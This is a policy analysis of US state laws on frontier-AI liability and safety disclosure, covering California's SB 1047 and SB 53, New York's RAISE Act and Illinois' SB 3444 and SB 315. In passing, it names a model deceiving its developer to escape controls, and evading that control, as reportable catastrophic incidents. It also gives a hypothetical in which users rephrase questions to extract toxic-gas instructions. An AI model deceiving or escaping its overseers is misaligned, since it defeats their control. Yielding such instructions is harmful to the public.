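| Trade groups | Put liability on the user who intended harm | Developer still liable if its model "materially enabled" the harm |
| Trade groups | Wait for federal safety standards | No delay, but state guidance had to be consistent with federal guidance |
| Trade groups | Stop treating size as a measure of risk | Computing and cost thresholds kept |
| Anthropic | End enforcement before harm | Court orders still available |
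| Anthropic | Incident reports due too soon | 72 hours kept |
| Anthropic | Customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |
| Anthropic | Whistleblower protections too broad | Mostly kept |
| Future of Life Institute | Drop the $500 million damage threshold | Kept |
| Future of Life Institute | Limit private donations to a planned public computing cluster | Donations allowed without such limits |
| Economic Security California Action | Keep fair-pricing rules for computing and models | Removed |

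The amendments only partly addressed Anthropic's concern about the Frontier Model Division. The company had called the division's guidance, backed by penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, too rigid for a young science. The amendments removed the division from the bill but gave the state's Government Operations Agency the power to write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague duty of reasonable care. Anthropic worried that audits might bring back some of the enforcement that legislators had removed elsewhere.

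In the letter, Anthropic also supported liability itself, praising the bill for making clear that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and for tying that responsibility to the quality of their protocols. Anthropic already had such a protocol, so the bill would have required competitors to adopt a practice it was already paying for. The company therefore had a commercial reason for its position, though its argument could still be right.

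OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to ask for federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Wiener answered that he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his bill but expected Congress to struggle to pass one. Partial concessions had therefore won over one large developer but not the others. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. The Senate had approved a stricter version 32 to 1 in May, so opposition among senators grew while the bill got weaker.

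### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, it regulated only the most expensive models, which might create a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

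CalChamber's coalition had made the first two arguments months earlier. In April it told the Senate committee that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, because small models could be more dangerous than large ones. In June it objected that the bill regulated the technology rather than its high-risk applications. Newsom's third argument partly matches the coalition's request that California wait for the new federal AI Safety Institute, whose work he cited. He may not have taken his reasons from the coalition, because academics and members of Congress were also pressing him to reject the bill.

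Newsom disagreed with the industry on other points in his veto message. The Chamber of Progress had called the bill's scenarios "speculative fiction", but Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the claim that the state had no role in AI risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified. He did not object to the penalties, the Attorney General's powers or the effects on startups and open models, which had taken up most of the summer's bargaining. But a veto message is a public justification, so those issues may still have influenced him.

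Newsom's case on the merits was mixed. Wiener had justified the threshold by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, which makes size a reasonable trigger for testing. The bill required developers to find out whether their large models were dangerous, without presuming that they were. The setting in which a model is deployed also doesn't matter much for the harms at issue, since someone seeking help with a pathogen could use the same general chatbot that writes cover letters.

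The bill's fixed $100 million cost threshold was a weakness. If computing prices halved, a training run of 10^26 operations that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though its abilities were unchanged. The Assembly committee had noticed in June that only the legislature could fix this. A lower or more flexible threshold would have addressed Newsom's concern about small models but increased his concern about burdening innovation.

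Senator Wiener complained in a statement that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Newsom promised to work on a replacement with researchers including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

SB 1047 became the example that later bills followed or avoided. Provisions such as published protocols and incident reports had drawn much less opposition than its liability terms, and the next year California enacted SB 53, a narrower law built on disclosure. In its August letter, Anthropic had warned that if companies only had to publish their safety plans, they could adopt very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It had therefore wanted disclosure backed by a stronger incentive,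 such as liability or regulated insurance.

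## 2025: California and New York replace liability with disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a working group to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Anthropic has since named Chief Global Affairs Officer. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and submit to independent evaluation, an approach they called "trust but verify."

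Senator Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on that advice. The first text, from early 2025, dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July he added duties for developers. That month, *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared SB 53 with similar bills in New York and Michigan and found that all three left out SB 1047's liability for developers, partly because it had been so controversial. Because the sponsors had already given up damages and a duty of reasonable care, the industry coalition did not need to bargain over them in 2025.

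### What SB 53 requires

The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Companies that train equally large models but earn less must publish a shorter report.

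Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

Only the Attorney General can sue over these duties, for at most $1 million per violation. The grounds are a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the company's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

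SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek penalties before any harm occurs. The final version of SB 1047 allowed penalties only for harm or an imminent threat, so SB 53 restored some pre-harm enforcement, but for a narrower set of failures and with smaller fines. In the earlier example, a precaution costs $1 million and skipping it has a one-in-four chance of being detected. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $250,000, so the company saves money by skipping the precaution, whereas a $10 million fine, with an expected cost of $2.5 million, would make the precaution worth buying. Under SB 53, even the $1 million fine applies only if the company promised the precaution in its framework, which it writes itself.

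The law's toughest liability term protects employees. Workers who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes this as a private right of action. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

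### What the late amendments removed

The bill was at its strongest in July, when it went to the Assembly's fiscal committee. It came out on August 29 with weaker terms, and Wiener amended it again on September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the following week, lists the main cuts and says legislators made them "to address opposition concerns."

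| Term | Before the late amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it could lead to safety risks | Report only if it causes death or injury |
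| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Certain employees only |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Assessments of internally used models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

The list contains no clause on damages or reasonable care, since the July text had none. The law's opening findings do state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care," but findings explain why a legislature acted and impose no duty.

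Phillips-Robins and Singer found no audit requirement in the bill on July 10. Lawmakers added one after that date but had removed it by September 5. No other clause came closer to the "verify" half of the working group's advice. Under the signed law, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to hire any.

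The change on stolen weights also made it harder for the state to act early. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away. But a company now doesn't have to report stolen weights to the state until someone is hurt. Even if no one is hurt, developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

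One late change made the bill stricter. The amendments lowered the catastrophic threshold from 100 people to 50, after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener at a hearing why it was so high. The Public Press divided the $1 million penalty by 50 victims and arrived at $20,000 a life. That comparison is misleading because the penalty punishes missing reports and broken promises, not the deaths, for which families could still sue.

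### Who supported SB 53 and who opposed it

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. By September more than 50 organizations supported it, including labor unions, children's groups and Anthropic. The Chamber of Progress and four other business groups opposed it. CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and one other group opposed it unless amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

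In a joint letter, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA welcomed the amendments and asked for more. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, a narrower whistleblower section or none at all, and a clear statement that developers have no duties for models that others have substantially modified. The signed law includes none of these changes. The groups also objected that the revenue threshold left out small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The working group had given the same warning. But CalChamber's coalition had fought SB 1047 the previous year partly on behalf of startups, and a threshold based only on computing power would have put more small companies under the full rules.

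Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, praising its reliance on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The company said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back their safety programs to get ahead. A year earlier, Anthropic had warned that companies could meet a pure disclosure rule with weak plans. It now suggested later improvements, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to update them three days before the endorsement.

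OpenAI asked Newsom to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state rules. The law does this only for incident reporting, and only where the state finds that a federal standard is at least as strict as its own. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. The eight Senate votes against it probably reflect opposition to the duties on developers, which the Senate had not voted on before. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

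### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

New York's legislature had passed its own, stricter bill in June. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores told Transformer, an AI news outlet, that he had sent the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill. Some offered substantive comments. He said some of those who declined, particularly venture capital groups in California, later became the most vocal opponents (Transformer, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

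The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to publish a safety protocol and implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm," and it barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes committed by a model acting on its own. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation and seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The bill created no private right of action.

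Trade groups objected most to the rules that applied before release. In May, several of them, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, signed a joint letter attacking the bill's "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" (R Street Institute, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). After the bill passed, NetChoice told Governor Kathy Hochul that the bill misplaced liability on developers (Hedger, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, 2025).

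CCIA (2025) objected more specifically that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The text that passed attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a better design or safeguard could reasonably have prevented the harm. CCIA had also objected to a ban on liability waivers, in which customers give up the right to sue, and the final text contains no such ban. It also lacks the whistleblower protection that California's committee found in an earlier version. The sponsors had therefore cut the bill before the governor received it.

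### The advertising campaign

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran the largest campaign that reporters documented. Transformer found that the group's Google ads against the RAISE Act had appeared more than six million times. The group also sent New Yorkers text messages and ran Facebook ads, some of which offered a form letter to send to the governor. Gounardes joked that by these accounts "the RAISE Act will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate."

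The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, Oracle, New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, joined in with ads from November 23 that warned about jobs. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that the ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The AI Alliance (2025) had already written to legislative leaders in June, in the name of the open-source community, that the bill's obligations were "unworkable."

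There is no evidence that any university approved the Alliance's ad campaign or lobbied against the bill, although Field's headline counts universities as part of the push against it. Field asked the member institutions whether they knew about the ads, and none gave her an answer. Their membership did give the Alliance an academic reputation.

Supporters had fewer ads, but 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received backed the bill, according to a later investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. On December 12, more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots and social media, urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped organize.

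### Hochul's redline

New York's governor can wait until late in the year to act on a bill and negotiate changes in the meantime. On December 9, Hochul sent the RAISE Act's sponsors a marked-up copy of the bill. Lapowsky reported in Transformer that it replaced the whole text with a minimally changed version of SB 53's, and that one person who had seen it described the message as "Take it or leave it."

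The sponsors won back some terms within days, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, repealed and replaced the June text. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Term | Passed, June 2025 | Redline, December 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
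|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as redline |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No special rule | No special rule |
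| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duty to report on reasonable belief | Yes | No | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it shows increased risk | Report only after harm | Report only after death or injury |
| Safety plan | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" risk | How the company "approaches" risks | How the company "handles" risks, "in detail" |

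The final text also adopts California's definition of catastrophe, which lowers the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 and covers more kinds of event, including a model that evades its developer's control. The threshold matters less than it did in June, because the definition then determined which models a company could not release and now mainly determines which risks the company must write about.

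Some losses drew less attention. The June text let state officials read safety protocols with almost no redactions, but the final text drops that right. It also drops the Attorney General's explicit power to seek a court order, although other New York law may still allow one. Incident reports now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which decides whether to pass them to the Attorney General, who still brings any lawsuits over them.

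That office is also the sponsors' main gain. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes to definitions. Large developers must register with it and pay its costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. That is nearly right, but New York's law includes the words "in detail", so its Attorney General has an argument against vague frameworks that California's Attorney General does not.

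Hochul wrote in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She often bargained over bills after they passed. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counted 228 bills, out of 856 that passed that year, that she vetoed or agreed to sign only with amendments.

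### Closed negotiations in both states

The public record shows what changed in both bills but not who wrote the changes. When the Public Press asked Wiener's staff why he had accepted the September amendments and who had worked on individual lines, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions." Twelve days after the last amendments, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The reporters then requested documents about his contacts with industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release any. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence.

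His communications director did name the participants in general terms, listing the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet. Together with the committee's statement that the cuts answered opponents' concerns, this is good evidence that industry objections caused the cuts as a group, though it doesn't connect any one cut to any one company.

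The New York governor's office does not publish its negotiations over chapter amendments. The redline became known because people who had read it described it anonymously to Transformer and Axios. Hochul's spokesperson declined to discuss its contents. Gounardes later confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on adopting California's approach and said, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

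The Public Press calculated that the industry-friendly provisions in the amended RAISE Act match the text of California's SB 53 by about 95%. This shows where the wording came from, but not who asked Hochul to use it. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* that AI companies and startups had been urging changes that would bring the bill closer to SB 53, which is consistent with her having acted for them. A super PAC backed by technology investors had also begun attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

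Other evidence fits that theory less well. Lapowsky's sources said the redline went further than Tech:NYC, the state's own industry group, had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. A governor might also think one standard for two large states is good policy. On the day Hochul signed, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment for reducing "patchwork policy."

### Ordinary lawsuits remain

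Neither law takes away the right to sue under ordinary tort law, so someone injured by a model can still bring a negligence suit in either state. Both laws contain a savings clause stating that their duties add to those under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." Hochul's rewrite kept this clause from New York's June text. Neither law treats a developer that followed its framework as having taken reasonable care. New York's law states that it creates no new private right of action, and it lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm, which the developer could normally argue anyway.

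The disclosure rules may help injured people in court. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and both laws make it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework. Other companies' frameworks could also help a plaintiff show what a careful developer does. No court has ruled on either use. A developer's lawyer would see this risk and recommend promising less in the framework. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a plaintiff would probably need a court's help to get them.

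### A first step or a ceiling

Supporters of the two laws argue that only disclosure could pass. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, Hochul could have vetoed another, and Congress had passed nothing. Woodside called transparency "evidence-generating policy," meaning that legislators will learn from published frameworks and incident reports which harms are real and which rules to write next. This approach also responds to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 had no empirical basis. Companies can now be penalized for breaking promises they could once abandon at will. Bores said in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that the New York deal had proved SB 53 was "merely a first step."

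Critics answer that the laws mostly require what the leading companies already did, and that the amendments removed the clauses that would have changed their behavior. A developer can still release a model after publishing test results that show serious danger. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and had become the ceiling. Large developers already had to follow SB 53, so copying it in New York mainly gave a second Attorney General the power to punish them.

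The critics' strongest argument is about incident reports. If the purpose of disclosure is to produce evidence for later laws, near misses are among the most useful events to record, since a catastrophe may have no precedent. Both states exempted the theft of a model from reporting unless someone was hurt, and California removed the audits that would have checked companies' claims about themselves. New York's office could fix part of this by rule if it decides that its power to add reporting requirements extends that far.

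The loss of New York's release ban is harder to judge. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the ban gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. Courts apply a similar standard in negligence cases, but they do so after an accident, when they know what went wrong. Under the ban, a judge would have had to decide from a company's test results whether an event that had never happened was too likely. Developers could not have known in advance which releases were banned, though that uncertainty might have made them more careful. The ban would have mattered most when a company's own tests showed grave danger and it planned to release the model anyway. The June text would have let the state go to court before such a release, but under the final text the state can act only if the company breaks its own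 framework or misleads the public.

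## 2026: Illinois weighs a liability shield and passes an audit law

The California and New York laws left ordinary negligence suits alone. In 2025, two other bills offered developers protection from those suits if they accepted some form of outside checking or disclosure. Illinois later considered a similar arrangement for catastrophes.

### Earlier offers of protection

SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, relied on private certification. Under the March 2025 version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim by showing that the product was certified when the harm occurred. This defense would not apply to claims of intentional misconduct.

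The committee called this an "immunity shield" and warned that immunity removes a company's reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the losses. It also found the checks on certifiers weak, because each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry and the Attorney General could not change a certifier's plan. The Attorney General could remove a certifier if a product it had approved caused significant harm, but that would not help people already hurt, because the developer's defense depended on the certificate it held when the injury happened.

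Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of bodies were qualified and that it was one of them. Twenty-one individuals supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, opposed it.

By May, the protection had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). An injured person suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would mainly have given the certificate more weight with a jury. The committee held the bill on May 23 (BillTrack50, 2025).

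The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a revised SB 813, under which a state commission would write standards for AI auditors and set the criteria for naming the most capable ones as IVOs. Its list of the bill's provisions includes no protection from lawsuits. Fathom gave up that protection but still sponsored the bill, which kept the state designation it hoped to receive. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade groups opposed it. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

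The other offer came from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) has the stated purpose of establishing "immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers." According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), the immunity would apply when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, used a developer's product in their work. The developer would first have to publish a model card, which describes a model's training, uses and limits, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that developers would have 30 days to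 update these documents after finding a significant failure, and could still be sued for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denies that the bill's protection for developers is "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals would keep their duty to check what an AI system tells them. But if a diagnostic tool missed a tumor because of a flaw that no careful doctor would have noticed, the patient would recover nothing from the doctor, who was not negligent, or from the developer, if it had published its documents. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

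### What SB 3444 would have protected

Both 2025 bills covered everyday injuries, but SB 3444 in Illinois covered only catastrophes. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met certain conditions. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. If a hacker used a model to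 shut down a power grid but directed the attack himself, the resulting harm would fall outside the definition. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models whose computing cost exceeded $100 million.

The shield applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments at release. The bill set no standard for the protocol's quality and required only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing, cybersecurity and risk thresholds. For each threshold, the developer had to give examples of what it "may" do if a model crossed it.

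Several clauses made the conditions easier still:

- A developer did not have to publish either document for a model that it reasonably expected to be no riskier than one it had already evaluated.
- A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety code for AI models. It could also sign an agreement that gave a US federal agency access to its models for testing.
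- Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework counted as compliance with the Illinois act.

A false statement to the Attorney General about a federal agreement would violate the act, but the bill set no penalty for it. The whole act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

SB 3444 was formally a safe harbor because its protection had conditions, but in practice it came close to immunity from negligence claims. Any company that published the documents and followed them would meet the conditions, however careless it was in other ways.

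### One attack under two rules

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that users who rephrase a question can sometimes get workable instructions for making a toxic gas. An engineer proposes a filter that would cost $1 million and delay the release by two weeks. The managers release the model without it because they think few people could carry out the instructions. Under its protocol, the company tests for chemical-weapon risks and may add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Someone then follows the instructions and releases the gas in a train station, seriously injuring 120 people.

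In an ordinary negligence suit, a survivor would have to show that a careful developer would have installed the filter, that the filter would probably have prevented the attack, and that this kind of misuse was foreseeable. The company's test results would be strong evidence of foreseeability. The company would argue that the attacker was responsible and could have found the instructions elsewhere, and a jury could side with either party.

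Under SB 3444 the survivor would need evidence that the company had been reckless, which generally means that it knew of a serious risk and consciously disregarded it. The managers' doubts about the public's chemistry skills might be careless, but they would help the managers against a charge of recklessness. The survivor could try to show that the company had broken its own protocol, but a protocol under which the company "may" add safeguards is hard to break. The bill did not specify who had to prove that its conditions were met. A court might put that burden on the company, since it was claiming protection, but most of the evidence would still be in the company's files.

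Under SB 3444, a negligent developer could owe less for a larger attack. If each victim's losses came to $2 million, the developer would owe nothing for an attack with 120 victims, compared with $240 million under ordinary law. If the attack had 90 victims, the bill would not apply and the developer would owe $180 million.

Bankruptcy already limits how much liability can deter catastrophic harm, as Shavell's work implies, and SB 3444 would have removed most of the remaining deterrence.

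### OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite sides

In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444. The excerpt in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a change of strategy, because OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make developers liable. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

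Anthropic came out against the bill the following week. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state and local governments, said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That overstates the shield, which left smaller harms and reckless conduct open to suit, but it was close to accurate for a careless developer facing claims from a mass-casualty attack.

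Two law professors also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low" for developers. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability for frontier AI, called the approach "pretty indefensible." Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored California's SB 53, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His group commissioned the question, and he described it without mentioning any of the bill's conditions, so the figure probably overstates opposition to SB 3444.

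SB 3444 would have given up Illinois residents' negligence claims in exchange for published safety protocols. The largest developers already had to publish such documents in California, and the bill accepted compliance with similar laws elsewhere, so residents would have received only documents they could already read online. A defender of the bill could still argue that a single verdict might destroy a company over one error of judgment, and that juries would judge that error with hindsight.

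### The bill Anthropic preferred

Anthropic supported Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Like New York's RAISE Act as first passed, the bill banned large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A developer's safety plan had to be good enough to prevent such a risk if followed. Auditors would check each year whether the company had followed its plan, whether the plan was too vague to tell, and whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

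The bill also required the operators of large chatbots to publish plans for protecting children. Only the Attorney General could seek fines against a company that failed to publish or follow its plan. The bill did not make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress, although Munis writes that it did. Families would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which the bill did not change.

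Neither company got its preferred bill. The legislature passed SB 315, which both companies endorsed.

| Term | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suits over catastrophes | Barred if the developer met the conditions | Unaffected | Expressly preserved |
| Release at unreasonable risk | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Safety plan | Needed only for protection | Must be able to prevent unreasonable risk | Must describe the company's approach |
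| Independent audit | None | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 |
| Theft of model weights | No duty to report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours, but only after death or injury |
| Highest penalty | None stated | $1 million, or $50,000 for chatbot operators | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 had been in the Senate since 2025 under the title "Business-Tech". On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with an AI safety bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Cunningham became a co-sponsor the same day. His own bill had gone back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had introduced the House version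 of SB 3261.

Most of the law follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold, requires developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, and uses New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for violations of these duties. Large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency, which can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to do so. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audit requirement is new and that advocates had failed to get one into either earlier law.

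The text changed a good deal in the ten days before the Senate vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) contains the May 11 version, and the Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the law as signed.

| Term | Text of May 11 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Who may audit | Anyone who follows best practices | A competent firm with no financial ties to the company |
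| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance found | "Material deviations" |
| State's access to the report | Redactions only where federal law requires | Redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
| Private right of action | Not mentioned | Expressly denied |
| Registration and fees | None | Yearly filing, and developers pay the law's running costs |

The later date, the wider redactions and the narrower reports favored developers, while the rules on auditors' independence favored the public. Legislators did not record who had asked for each change. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, would have freed the original developer from responsibility for versions of its model that unaffiliated people created, but this clause was not in the final text. CalChamber and its allies had asked California for a similar clause the year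 before.

The clause denying a private right of action probably changed little, because the May 11 text already let only the Attorney General collect penalties. It does stop plaintiffs from arguing that the statute implies a right to sue. People can still bring ordinary negligence claims, which another clause preserves in the same words as California's and New York's laws.

### Who opposed it and why both companies backed it

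The American Innovators Network, the Andreessen Horowitz-backed group that had campaigned against the RAISE Act, opposed SB 315 along with other technology trade groups, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The bill's revenue threshold meant it would have little direct effect on startups. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to a political fund with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz backing, expressed support for the bill only after it passed. Backers of the same fund had thus ended up on different sides of the bill.

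OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 was a marked change from April, when it backed a bill that would have barred most catastrophe claims. SB 315 gave OpenAI no such protection, but it did not increase the company's exposure to lawsuits. OpenAI had told Munis that it hoped state laws would shape a national framework, and three similar state laws are easier to follow than three different ones. Transformer inferred from the two endorsements that the leading developers did not expect compliance to be burdensome. This is plausible because both companies already publish most of what Illinois requires, and the main new cost is an audit that their largest competitors must also buy.

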